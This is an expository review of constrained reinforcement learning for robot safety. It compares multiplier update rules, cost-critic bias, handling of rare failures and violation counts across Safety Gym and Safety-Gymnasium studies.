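Stooke and colleagues added the PID rule to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks. A point robot, a car or a four-legged robot called Doggo had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Cost limits ranged from 25 to 200 per 1,000-step episode. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, set K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1, and ran each setting four times.

With the integral term alone, a high enough K_I eliminated the cost swings but reduced the final return. On the task where Doggo presses buttons, this happened because the share of the objective's weight on cost jumped between its extremes at K_I = 0.1, so many updates ignored either reward or cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight held fairly steady, most of the cost swings disappeared and return stayed high.

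Plotting final return against cumulative excess cost shows the benefit of the proportional term more directly. On a harder task in which Doggo walks to goals, adding this term gave combinations of high return and low excess cost that the integral term alone did not reach at any gain. The proportional term reduced cumulative excess cost on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1, but above that the integral term dominated.

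To test the derivative term, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. With the term, cost rose more gradually and overshot less. They also rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, which made learning nearly identical when rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. This removes one reason to retune the gains for each task.

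These six-year-old results established that damping works in simulation. But Stooke and colleagues chose the gains by hand, and four runs per setting give little evidence of how often a run goes badly wrong by chance.

### No rule was best at every limit

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, asked how close automatic updates come to the best achievable trade-off. They trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They ran each combination with ten seeds, for 35 million steps per run. The whole study, including the tests of automatic updates, used 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours.

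The fixed values trace a frontier of return against cost for each task. Its slope, the return gained per additional unit of cost, varied both within and between tasks. For a point robot running around a circle, return fell steeply when cost went below about 20 but changed little above that. For a one-legged hopper with a speed limit, the frontier was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. For a button-pressing task, the frontier was almost straight. A straight frontier is probably hard for any multiplier method, because one value of λ suits almost every point on it and a small error in λ can move the policy far along it. The two-gait robot had the same problem at λ = 1.

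Spoor and colleagues then compared the ordinary gradient update, the PID update and the best fixed λ at two cost limits per task. Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven of the 16 comparisons, the PID update in six and the fixed λ in two. In the remaining comparison, no method met the limit. The ranking could reverse within a task:

| Task and cost limit | Gradient: return | Gradient: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
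|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot pushing a box, 10 | 0.59 | 8.9 | 1.98 | 10.7 |
| Point robot pushing a box, 25 | 4.38 | 25.4 | 5.49 | 20.4 |
| Ant with a speed limit, 25 | 3,387 | 27.8 | 3,332 | 18.6 |
| Ant with a speed limit, 400 | 2,727 | 323 | 2,204 | 377 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. In the last row, the standard deviation of the PID return is 4,392, about twice its mean. Spoor and colleagues point out that a method can meet the limit on average while individual runs violate it. They raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one that must actually be met.

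Using the best fixed λ did not solve the problem either. The average cost exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 comparisons, but was far below it on the circle task with a limit of 25, at only 4.8.

The PID result is limited because the study tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used a K_P of 0.25 or 1. In the walking example, an integral gain of 0.0001 would need a K_P of at least 0.02 to prevent oscillation, 200 times the value in the study. The study was therefore probably closer to a comparison of two integral controllers than to a test of strong damping. The integral gain was also so low that being 10 over the limit for all 1,750 updates of a run would add only 1.75 to λ. This may be why, on a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the PID update finished at a cost of 27.5 and the gradient update at 9.1.

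The study also scored only the last 5% of training, so it does not measure how many violations occurred earlier. It shows that a PID rule with commonly used settings does not reliably give a better final policy.

### A moving target for the cost

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to the multiplier. Substituting their estimate of the disturbance from noise and policy changes into the formula for λ gives a PID rule with two modifications. A single setting, the observer gain, strengthens all three terms together, and the terms use the distance from a moving target instead of from d.

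The target starts at the robot's current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. If the walking robot starts at zero and its cost rises by 1 per iteration, the target can level off toward 25 from below, so penalties begin before the robot reaches the limit. If the robot starts at 45, the target allows violations at first by design. With a tightening speed of 0.1 per iteration, a robot that followed the target exactly would accumulate 400 units of cost above the limit.

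Zhang and colleagues tested the rule with two on-policy algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and two off-policy algorithms, DDPG and TD3. In one task a car pushes a box, and in the other a race car drives to goals. The table gives the percentage of training spent violating the limit.

| Algorithm and task | Integral update | PID update | ADRC update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, race car | 81 | 72 | 47 |
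| TRPO, pushing | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, race car | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, pushing | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, race car | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3, pushing | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, race car | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC runs violated the limit least often in every comparison, but still did so for 29% to 71% of training. ADRC hardly helped on the race car task with the off-policy algorithms, which make better use of scarce robot data.

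The moving target seems to matter more than the observer. With PPO on the race car task, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, while removing the observer gain raised it to 54%. The full method's rate was 47% in the table, which uses a separate set of runs. The rate for the integral update with TRPO varied even more, from 64% in one comparison to 87% in another. Differences of 10 or 20 points between rules are therefore weak evidence unless they recur across tasks.

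The theory gives a lower bound for the observer gain, which the algorithm estimates during training, but the user must still choose the other gains. Raising the proportional gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%, close to the 79% recorded with PID.

### Augmented Lagrangian methods

An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty to the usual objective. In Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 conference paper, the policy faces an effective price on cost of:

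max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d))

The penalty factor σ acts like a proportional gain. This formula uses the predicted excess of the policy being optimized, so the effective multiplier can rise during an update without waiting for the next batch. After the update, λ is set to the effective multiplier, and σ grows if violations remain too large.

The squared term can also lower the penalty per unsafe step before the robot is back under the limit, and raise it before the robot exceeds the limit again. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this penalty is zero at 10 unsafe steps below the limit and rises as the number of unsafe steps increases. But if λ is zero, the penalty is zero everywhere below the limit, so a robot that starts safe is not penalized before its first violation.

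Dai and colleagues compared their augmented method with PID, CPO and several others on eight tasks. Their method and the PID version of PPO both met every limit on average, but the augmented method usually earned more reward, for example 23.6 against 11.3 when a point robot drove to goals. Costs varied a lot around these averages, though. When a car pressed buttons, the reported cost was 23.9 ± 52.3 against a limit of 25.

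In May 2026, a different group, Zhang and colleagues, combined the squared penalty with a new way to train a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier, λ. The usual gradient step changes the network's parameters in response to violations, which can also shift λ in states where it was already correct. The new method first calculates the correct λ for each sampled state, then trains the network to output those values.

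Zhang and colleagues ran SAC-ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and four million steps per run. The baselines included versions of soft actor-critic with a single multiplier, a PID rule, or a multiplier network trained by gradient steps. SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. PID and an earlier augmented method reduced the oscillations but often lowered return. When Zhang and colleagues put gradient steps back into SAC-ALaM, its oscillations increased, which supports their explanation.

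The only evidence on violations during training is learning curves, without totals. The theory requires an expected discounted cost of zero from each state, but the experiments allowed 0.1. The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, which is generally not true for neural networks.

### Penalties that begin below the limit

A multiplier that starts at zero and rises only after a violation cannot prevent the first one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, put a price on cost before the robot reaches the limit. Their Proactive CPO shares the abbreviation PCPO with projection-based CPO but works differently. It uses a barrier, a penalty that grows as the remaining room shrinks. If g is the predicted cost minus the limit, the barrier is:

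- −(1/τ)·log(−g) when g ≤ −1/τ²
- τg − (1/τ)·log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise

The slope of the barrier replaces λ. Below the limit, it equals 1/(τ × room left), capped at τ. With τ = 10, the slope is 0.1 when there is room for one more unsafe step and 1 when there is room for 0.1. The walking robot needs a slope of 1, so it would settle at 24.9 unsafe steps. It would not overshoot, because the slope depends only on the current number of unsafe steps, not on a running sum that must come back down.

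That calculation assumes exact costs. If each batch's cost estimate is off by about 5 unsafe steps, the algorithm cannot distinguish a cost of 24.9 from one of 30. A smaller τ starts the penalty earlier but also lowers its maximum weight. At τ = 1, the walking robot settles at a cost of 24, but a robot that needs a penalty weight of 3 after learning to run would exceed the limit indefinitely. Proactive CPO also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit, which is meant to favor actions that reduce cost.

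Yang and colleagues tested Proactive CPO on four speed-limit tasks and two circle tasks, using six seeds and four baselines, none of which used PID. For a simulated cheetah with a limit of 450, Proactive CPO finished at a cost of 432 ± 16, while a Lagrangian version of TRPO finished at 515 ± 294. Proactive CPO's learning curves also look steadier, but the paper doesn't report total violations during training.

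The paper includes a proposition that its method's cumulative violation is lower than that of Lagrangian methods by a gap that grows without limit. This cannot be true in general if safe policies don't reduce the total. In the walking example, the PI version's total stops growing at 400 units of excess, and no method can have a negative total, so the gap cannot exceed 400 units.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) also recalculates the price after each batch without a running sum. λ is the value that satisfies:

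λ = β(c + m − d)

The result is kept between zero and a maximum, which was 10 in the experiments. The average cost is c, and m is another average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and the penalty starts when the cost reaches half the limit. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the multiplier is 1 at a cost of 17.5, so the walking robot, which needs a multiplier of 1, would settle there. A robot that needed a multiplier of 3 would settle at a cost of 27.5, slightly over the limit.

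The paper is one of the few that reports violations over the whole of training:

| Task and method | Updates over the limit | Average excess per update |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 |
| Ant, structural dual adaptation | 6.7% | 0.18 |
| Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 |
| Walker2d, structural dual adaptation | 13.0% | 1.41 |

Each method had five runs with a constraint limit of 25. The multiplier λ changed about ten times as much per update as it did under PPO-Lagrangian, so reducing violations does not require a smoother multiplier.

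Part of the improvement may come from aiming below the limit. A simpler version with a fixed trigger at half the limit violated the constraint in 24.8% of updates on Ant, compared with 52.9% for a version with the trigger at the limit. The adaptive rule reduced this to 6.7%, so the early trigger does not explain all of the improvement. But the experiments did not include PPO-Lagrangian with a stricter limit, which would be the simplest way to gain a similar margin.

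The training-time comparison also leaves out PID, but PID is among the baselines on HASARD, a set of visual tasks in a 3D game environment. The average cost of structural dual adaptation met the limit in all 18 settings, while that of PID met it in nine and exceeded it by at most 5% in the others. These are costs at the end of training, and the PID runs came from an archive.

### The price of tuning on a robot

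Across these studies, damping and early penalties usually reduce oscillation in simulation. Researchers found the gains that achieve this by training repeatedly, which is easy in simulation but slow on a real robot. At 50 steps a second, a real Doggo would need more than nine days to complete one 40-million-step run by Stooke and colleagues. Testing each combination of four integral gains and three proportional gains once would take 111 days. Testing the 25 fixed multipliers that Spoor and colleagues tried would take more than 200 days for one seed of one task.

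On a robot, the failed settings would also cause damage. In the ADRC experiments, finding the proportional gain with a 20% violation rate would have required completing another training run with a 70% violation rate. One run per setting might not even identify the better gain, because results vary so much between seeds.

Structural dual adaptation may need less of this search. It used the same default settings on HASARD and the speed-limit tasks, and the final cost stayed below 25 when the experimenters varied β from 0.1 to infinity. However, this test measured the final policy's cost, and a setting that produces a safe final policy can still cause many violations during training. Engineers could instead choose the gains in a simulator, but those gains will suit the robot only if its cost responds to λ roughly as it does in the simulator, with a similar delay.

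## Controlled experiments on cost critics and rare failure signals

The rule for updating the multiplier λ determines how heavily cost counts against reward. Training also needs a cost critic to estimate how much cost each action will lead to. If the estimate is too low, the robot can learn dangerous actions even when λ is well tuned.

### Why the critic trails the policy

A cost critic, Q_C(s, a), predicts the total future cost of taking action a in state s. It could learn from the summed costs of complete episodes, but these sums vary a lot. Most critics therefore learn by bootstrapping, in which an earlier prediction forms part of the training target:

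target = c + γ·Q_C(s′, a′)

Here c is the cost of the step just taken, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. Suppose the robot stumbles and hits the floor 20 steps later. The first update raises the cost estimate only for the last step before the fall. That estimate then enters the target for the step before it, so the increase moves back through the episode one step at a time.

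Off-policy algorithms usually compute the targets with a target network, a copy of the critic that moves a small fraction of the way toward the critic at each update. With a common fraction of 0.005, the copy lags the critic by about 200 updates, so a failure signal needs about 4,000 updates to propagate back 20 steps. At one update per step and 50 steps a second, that takes 80 seconds of walking.

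The replay buffer, which stores past steps for reuse, can cause a much longer lag. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a buffer of one million steps for every method it compares. Once the buffer is full, the average step in it is 500,000 steps old, or nearly three hours of robot time. If the robot changed its gait 50,000 steps ago, only 5% of the data shows the new gait. The old data is still valid because the target uses the current policy's next action, but it contains few of the states that the new gait reaches, so the network has to extrapolate in those states.

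PPO-Lagrangian and CPO avoid the replay lag because they train on fresh episodes. But their critics also have no cost data for states that only the next policy will visit.

Choosing actions by their estimated cost biases the critic toward underestimating cost. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero, but the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 6.9. A policy that favors low-cost actions will tend to choose that action, and the underestimate enters the next target. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes this effect for learning from recorded data and warns that bootstrapping can accumulate it into a large bias. At γ = 0.99, if the effect lowers every target by 0.02, the estimates end up 2 too low. The paper adds that a reward critic can tolerate such errors as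 long as it ranks the actions correctly. An underestimated cost, however, can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit.

### One update in the wrong direction

Suppose the walking robot has a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, λ is 1, and the policy can keep its current stride or lengthen it. The buffer contains few long strides, so the critic underestimates their cost.

| | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost | Score with true cost | Score with estimate |
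|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current stride | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Longer stride | 110 | 40 | 22 | 70 | 88 |

The policy switches to the longer stride, and the next batch averages 40 unsafe steps, 15 over the limit. If the algorithm updates λ from the critic's estimate of 22, λ falls because the estimate is below the limit. If it uses the measured cost, λ rises by 0.15 per batch at a step size of 0.01.

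Measured costs do not fully solve the problem. While the critic estimates that the strides' costs differ by only 2, λ has to exceed 5 before the shorter stride scores higher, which takes 27 batches. With accurate estimates, any λ above 0.5 is enough. By the time the critic learns the true cost, λ may be far too high, making the policy overcautious. In practice the critic would probably improve in fewer than 27 batches, but the robot has to take the long strides to supply the data.

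*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that critic bias was enough to prevent its agents from learning safe policies when the critic was also used to set λ. Standard corrections did not help. The paper attributes the bias to off-policy learning, bootstrapping and the limited view of the environment that camera images give. Setting λ from the real cost of each training episode worked, as long as λ changed slowly enough.

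Keswani and colleagues raise the same objection to worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which updates λ from the critic's estimate of risk. Their method, SL-SAC, uses the costs of recent episodes instead. PPO-Lagrangian already updates λ from measured costs, so it avoids this problem.

### Experiments that isolate the critic

Most papers compare complete algorithms that differ in several ways, so a lower cost does not show that the cost critic was responsible. A few experiments come closer to isolating the critic's effect.

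*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the cost critic's estimates with the true values during training. In a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, the critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit. The underestimation may not have caused the violations, because a policy that moves into unfamiliar, dangerous states would produce both.

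Keswani and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing only the cost critic's optimizer. One version used AdamW, a standard optimizer, and the other added random noise to the critic's parameters. With the noise, a simulated two-legged walker did not stay consistently safe late in training, and the cost estimates for a simulated cheetah swung more widely and converged more slowly. Errors in the critic can therefore cause violations, but the experiment made the critic worse on purpose, so it does not show how many violations an ordinary critic causes.

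The reward critic can also contribute to constraint violations, because overestimating reward can draw the policy toward danger just as underestimating cost can. In another test, Keswani and colleagues varied the noise in the reward critic while leaving the policy and cost-critic updates unchanged. One version produced temporary cost spikes.

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how choosing actions by a safety critic's ranking affects a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. At each step, a trained policy proposed 50 actions and the critic ranked them. The experimenters kept the policy and critic fixed and varied which rank the arm used, with 20 trials per setting. Safety generally improved as the arm used higher-ranked actions, but the tenth-ranked action worked better than the top-ranked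 one and was the best overall. Jang and colleagues explain that the top-ranked action is more likely to be unlike anything in the training data, where the critic's score is unreliable.

### When failures are rare

Costs are even harder for the critic to predict if the only signal is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. If 1% of episodes end in a fall, a batch of 30 episodes contains no falls 74% of the time. The measured cost is then zero, and λ decreases even though the policy has not become safer.

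Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the true failure rate is 1%. A batch with no falls lowers λ by 0.005K, where K is the step size, and a batch with one fall raises it by about 0.028K. λ rises on average, as it should, but it decreases in most batches because they contain no falls. The upward trend exceeds two standard deviations of the noise only after about 53 batches, which is about 1,600 episodes and 16 falls.

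Confirming that a policy is safe also takes many episodes. The table shows how many consecutive failure-free episodes an engineer would need to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given value. Episodes are assumed to be independent and 20 seconds long.

| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 30 episodes | Failure-free episodes needed | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 | 10 minutes |
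| 1% | 74% | 299 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 | 16.6 hours |

A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the value in the middle row, would complete 299 episodes without a failure only 22% of the time. The policy also has to stay the same throughout the test. If training updates it every 30 episodes, a run of 299 successes covers ten policies and gives little evidence about the latest one.

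Few of the critic's updates include a fall. With 1,000-step episodes and a 1% failure rate, a buffer of a million steps contains about ten falls. If each update draws 256 steps at random, only about one update in 390 includes a fall. The rest train the critic on steps with zero cost, and the targets for those steps reflect a future fall only if an earlier update has propagated its cost backward.

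EigenSafe is designed for these binary failure labels. In the long run, a fixed policy's survival probability shrinks by about the same factor at every step. EigenSafe learns this factor together with a relative safety score for each action. A factor of 0.9999 gives roughly a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, while 0.999 gives only about 37%, so a small error in the factor can greatly change the estimated chance of survival. In four simulated tasks, EigenSafe balanced reward and safety better than three other methods. The comparison used policies from the end of training, so it does not show how many failures occurred during training. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may overestimate safety early in training and that it needs failures to learn from.

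### Critics that overestimate danger

One remedy is to make the critic assume that unfamiliar actions are dangerous. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the critic's training loss:

α·(average Q_C for recorded actions − average Q_C for the current policy's actions)

Minimizing this term raises the estimated failure probability of actions that are likely under the current policy and lowers it for actions already in the buffer. The weight α controls the strength of the effect.

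The critic also screens each action before the robot takes it. The program draws actions from the policy, up to 100 times, until it finds one whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold. If none passes, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the difference between the allowed failure probability and the failure rate in the previous round of training. With an allowed probability of 3%, γ = 0.99 and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003. One failure in 30 episodes makes the threshold negative, so no action can pass.

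The theory subtracts Δ/(1 − γ) from CPO's worst-case bound, where Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. A large enough Δ would cancel the worst-case error, but at the settings Bharadhwaj and colleagues used in their experiments, it would have to be at least 28. Δ cannot exceed 2 because the advantages are differences between failure probabilities, so the bound cannot guarantee that the policies meet the limit.

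Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, including one where a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Quite a few failures occurred even when the allowed failure probability was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each, which is at most 83 minutes at 50 steps a second.

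It is unclear how much of the improvement came from pessimism. The closest comparison method, which used an ensemble of 20 ordinary safety critics, also brought failures close to zero, but later in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also set the weight α to 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance. A run with α = 0 would have shown whether screening actions with an ordinary critic is enough.

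Pessimism can also stop the robot from exploring, because every action looks unsafe if the estimates are too high. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore stop searching for a safe action after 100 draws, which they acknowledge breaks the safety guarantee early in training.

Later work applies pessimism more selectively. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises cost estimates only for actions that are unsafe or unlike the recorded data. *Don't Trade Off Safety* judges safety by an upper confidence bound on cost, which leaves fewer policies to choose from. Both methods learn from fixed datasets, so they give no direct evidence about violations during trial-and-error learning.

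*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as a key factor in violations during training. Its method, MICE, remembers unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost in similar states. MICE significantly reduced violations while earning rewards similar to those of other methods. The memory helps only after the agent has reached an unsafe state.

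### Critics that predict a range of costs

A distributional critic predicts how much the cost may vary as well as its average. The original version of WCSAC assumes a normal distribution, as Kim and Oh's method does, and predicts its mean μ and standard deviation σ. It estimates the risk for the worst 10% of outcomes as μ + 1.755σ.

If a fall has a cost of 1, ends the episode and has a probability of 1%, then μ is 0.01 and σ is about 0.1, ignoring discounting. The formula gives a risk of about 0.18, while the true average of the worst tenth is 0.1, so it overestimates the risk in this case. But if the buffer contains no falls, a critic that fits the data predicts zero for both μ and σ, and the safety margin disappears. A distributional critic represents the randomness in recorded outcomes, not uncertainty about states outside its training data.

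*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested WCSAC with λ fixed at 5, so multiplier oscillations could not affect the result. It trained three policies on each of four simulated locomotion tasks with a limit of 25, then ran each policy for 100 episodes. On the cheetah and ant tasks, every policy's average over its worst 10 episodes stayed within the limit, but on the other two tasks, at least one policy's average exceeded it.

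Keswani and colleagues compared SL-SAC with a version of WCSAC that does not assume a normal distribution. On ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, the average cost of the final policies was within the limit on all ten for SL-SAC, on nine for WCSAC and on six for an ordinary Lagrangian soft actor-critic. WCSAC sometimes earned much less reward than the Lagrangian method, such as 5.5 compared with 15.0 on a task where a point robot drives to goals. SL-SAC also differs from WCSAC in its reward critics and λ updates, so these scores do not isolate the effect of its cost critic.

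SL-SAC has a bound on the error in its estimated tail cost. If the typical error across the predicted distribution is e, the error in the average of the worst fraction ε is at most e/√ε, or about 3.2e for the worst tenth. Because e is unknown during training, Keswani and colleagues leave out the safety margin based on the bound. They justify this by showing that the critic's training loss quickly becomes small. But the training targets contain the critic's own predictions, so a small loss only shows that the predictions are consistent with each other and with the recorded costs. For example, if the buffer contains no failures, a critic that predicts zero everywhere has zero loss.

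SL-SAC also updates λ from the average cost of the worst recent episodes, which gives a stronger signal than the overall average. If one of the last 100 episodes ended in a fall, the overall average is 0.01 and the average of the worst half is 0.02. With no recent falls, both are zero. When Keswani and colleagues varied the fraction of episodes used, focusing on worse episodes reduced cost during training, while using all episodes often left cost near or above the limit. The fraction affects both λ and the policy's penalty, so this test doesn't separate their effects.

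*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu et al., 2026) describes an earlier method that combines a distributional critic with a safety threshold that changes during training to compensate for fitting errors.

### Supplying failures in advance

Engineers can also give the critic examples of danger before training starts. Recovery RL, which uses a separate policy to return the agent to safety, pretrains its critic this way. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to avoid traps. They added 1,000 steps labeled safe or unsafe to the replay buffer, and failures fell for every method, especially theirs. Because the algorithms stayed the same, this is good evidence that having too little data about danger contributes to early failures.

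Besides providing more examples, the labels may have helped by signaling danger to the critic earlier. In normal training, the car received a failure signal only after it had spent enough time in traps to use up its health. The added data marked every step inside a trap as unsafe.

For the walking robot, 1,000 steps are only 20 seconds of data, but someone has to collect and label them. Using data from a simulator or an older gait would avoid new falls, but that data may omit the states in which the new policy fails.

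### Replacing a rare signal with a frequent one

A denser cost gives the critic information before anything fails. It may depend on the distance to an obstacle, the robot's tilt, or a predicted risk, as in CPO's cost shaping. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also trained the car with a penalty for every step in a trap, and their method again had fewer failures than the others. They describe this as easier than learning from the binary signal.

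Mestres and colleagues switched to a denser cost because a pure indicator constraint, which records only whether an episode stayed safe throughout, tended to stall learning. In their smoothed cost, the small credit for a safe step depends on h, a measure of how far the robot is inside the safe set:

cost of a safe step = (δ/N)·(e^(−h) − 1)

For the humanoid, with an allowed failure probability δ of 0.1 and N = 500 steps per episode, staying at the edge of the safe region for the whole episode raises the total cost by at most 0.1 compared with staying far inside it, while a single unsafe step raises it by about 1. Unlike the indicator, the new cost scores every step separately and varies with distance. The result does not show whether both changes were necessary.

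A dense cost can also change what the limit means. Suppose the cost rises evenly from 0 at a tilt of 10 degrees to 1 at 30 degrees. A robot that leans 20 degrees for 50 steps uses up a limit of 25 without falling, while one that slips on a wet floor may fall before it accumulates much cost. Engineers could train the policy on the dense cost and still count actual falls when they set λ, but λ would then depend on rare events again.

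### Indicator costs and normalized multipliers

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) argue for keeping indicator costs because their limits are easy to understand. They average each 0/1 cost over the steps in a batch, so a limit of 0.01 means the behavior may occur in 1% of steps. With other kinds of cost, a designer may first have to train without constraints to find a sensible limit.

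Their method also prevents λ from growing indefinitely while an agent searches for a safe behavior. With K constraints, each multiplier is:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Training adjusts the values zₖ, while a₀ sets the share left for reward. The weights on reward and the constraints add to 1. If five constraints and the reward have equal values, each gets one sixth of the weight.

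Roy and colleagues tested this normalization on its own by giving a simulated video-game character an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced it with a feasible constraint for another 2.5 million. Without normalization, λ kept growing, the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. Normalization kept both λ and the critic's loss bounded. Instability can therefore spread from the multiplier to the critic, as well as from the critic to the multiplier.

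Normalization limits the size of λ but adds no information about rare events. It suits constraints such as staying out of lava 99% of the time, where a large batch usually contains some violations. If a robot falls once in 100,000 steps, most batches still have an average cost of zero.

With five constraints, the game character learned to satisfy all of them but never completed its task. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a constraint that it must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. This led training through policies that broke the other constraints before it reached one that met them all. Those violations are harmless in a video game, but a robot trained this way would commit them in the physical world.

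## How many violations simulated benchmarks record

Many of the experiments described so far used Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Violations in a simulator do no damage, so researchers can run a method for ten million steps or more and record every unsafe step. Few publish the total, but some report enough to calculate it.

### Robots, hazards and costs

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one motor for turning and another for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels. Doggo has four legs, each with two controls at the hip and one at the knee. In each task, the robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The obstacles are circular hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins, and the layout changes at random in every episode. The suite has 18 tasks with constraints, half of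 them densely packed with obstacles.

Each step is scored 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used 1,000-step episodes with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. A run that stayed exactly at the limit would contain 250,000 unsafe steps for Point or Car and 2.5 million for Doggo, which is nearly 14 hours at 50 steps a second.

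Falls contribute little to these figures. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that it should stay upright even when its actions are random, and its costs come from what it walks into. The suite therefore provides little evidence of how often a less stable robot would fall while learning to walk.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a race car, a four-legged ant, tasks with speed limits, and tasks in which the robot relies on camera images. It also added a pair of robotic hands that must throw and catch a ball while keeping one finger's joints within a restricted range. In one version, a joint that can move 20 degrees either way may move only 10. The usual limit on violations is still 25.

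### Lagrangian methods against CPO

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The table averages the results over all 18 tasks, with three runs per task. Each figure is relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 in every column.

| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
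| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO's final policies still had 59% of the excess cost of unconstrained PPO, while the Lagrangian methods had 2% to 3%. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, called Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". The result was surprising because the 2017 experiments had favored CPO.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to its approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder than the earlier ones. Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but λ keeps rising while the measured cost is above the limit. CPO carries nothing over from one update to the next, so if it consistently underestimates the cost, the policy can stay over the limit indefinitely. Ray and colleagues also left out the cost shaping that had largely made up for these errors in 2017.

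The Lagrangian methods kept costs low partly by doing less of the task. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054. CPO's return was 0.55, but its final cost exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO's did. The Point tasks are better evidence for the Lagrangian approach, because TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 57% of PPO's return there with 1.4% of PPO's excess cost.

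Later results do not give a consistent ranking of the methods. On the 20 less crowded navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues report final costs above the limit on six tasks for PPO-Lagrangian and on 12 each for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Some of the differences come from the code. On a task where a car had to press buttons, three implementations of CPO finished with costs of about 44, 91 and 83, and the gap between the first two is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

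Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training than CPO did both far above the cost limit and far below it. A method can therefore produce a better final policy even if its costs vary more during training.

### From cost rates to unsafe steps

Multiplying the cost rate by the number of training steps gives the number of unsafe steps. The 2019 averages can't be converted this way because they are relative to PPO's cost rate, which differs between tasks. If PPO's rate on some task were 0.10, PPO-Lagrangian's relative rate of 0.245 would mean 0.0245 × 10 million = 245,000 unsafe steps, and CPO's 0.646 would mean 646,000.

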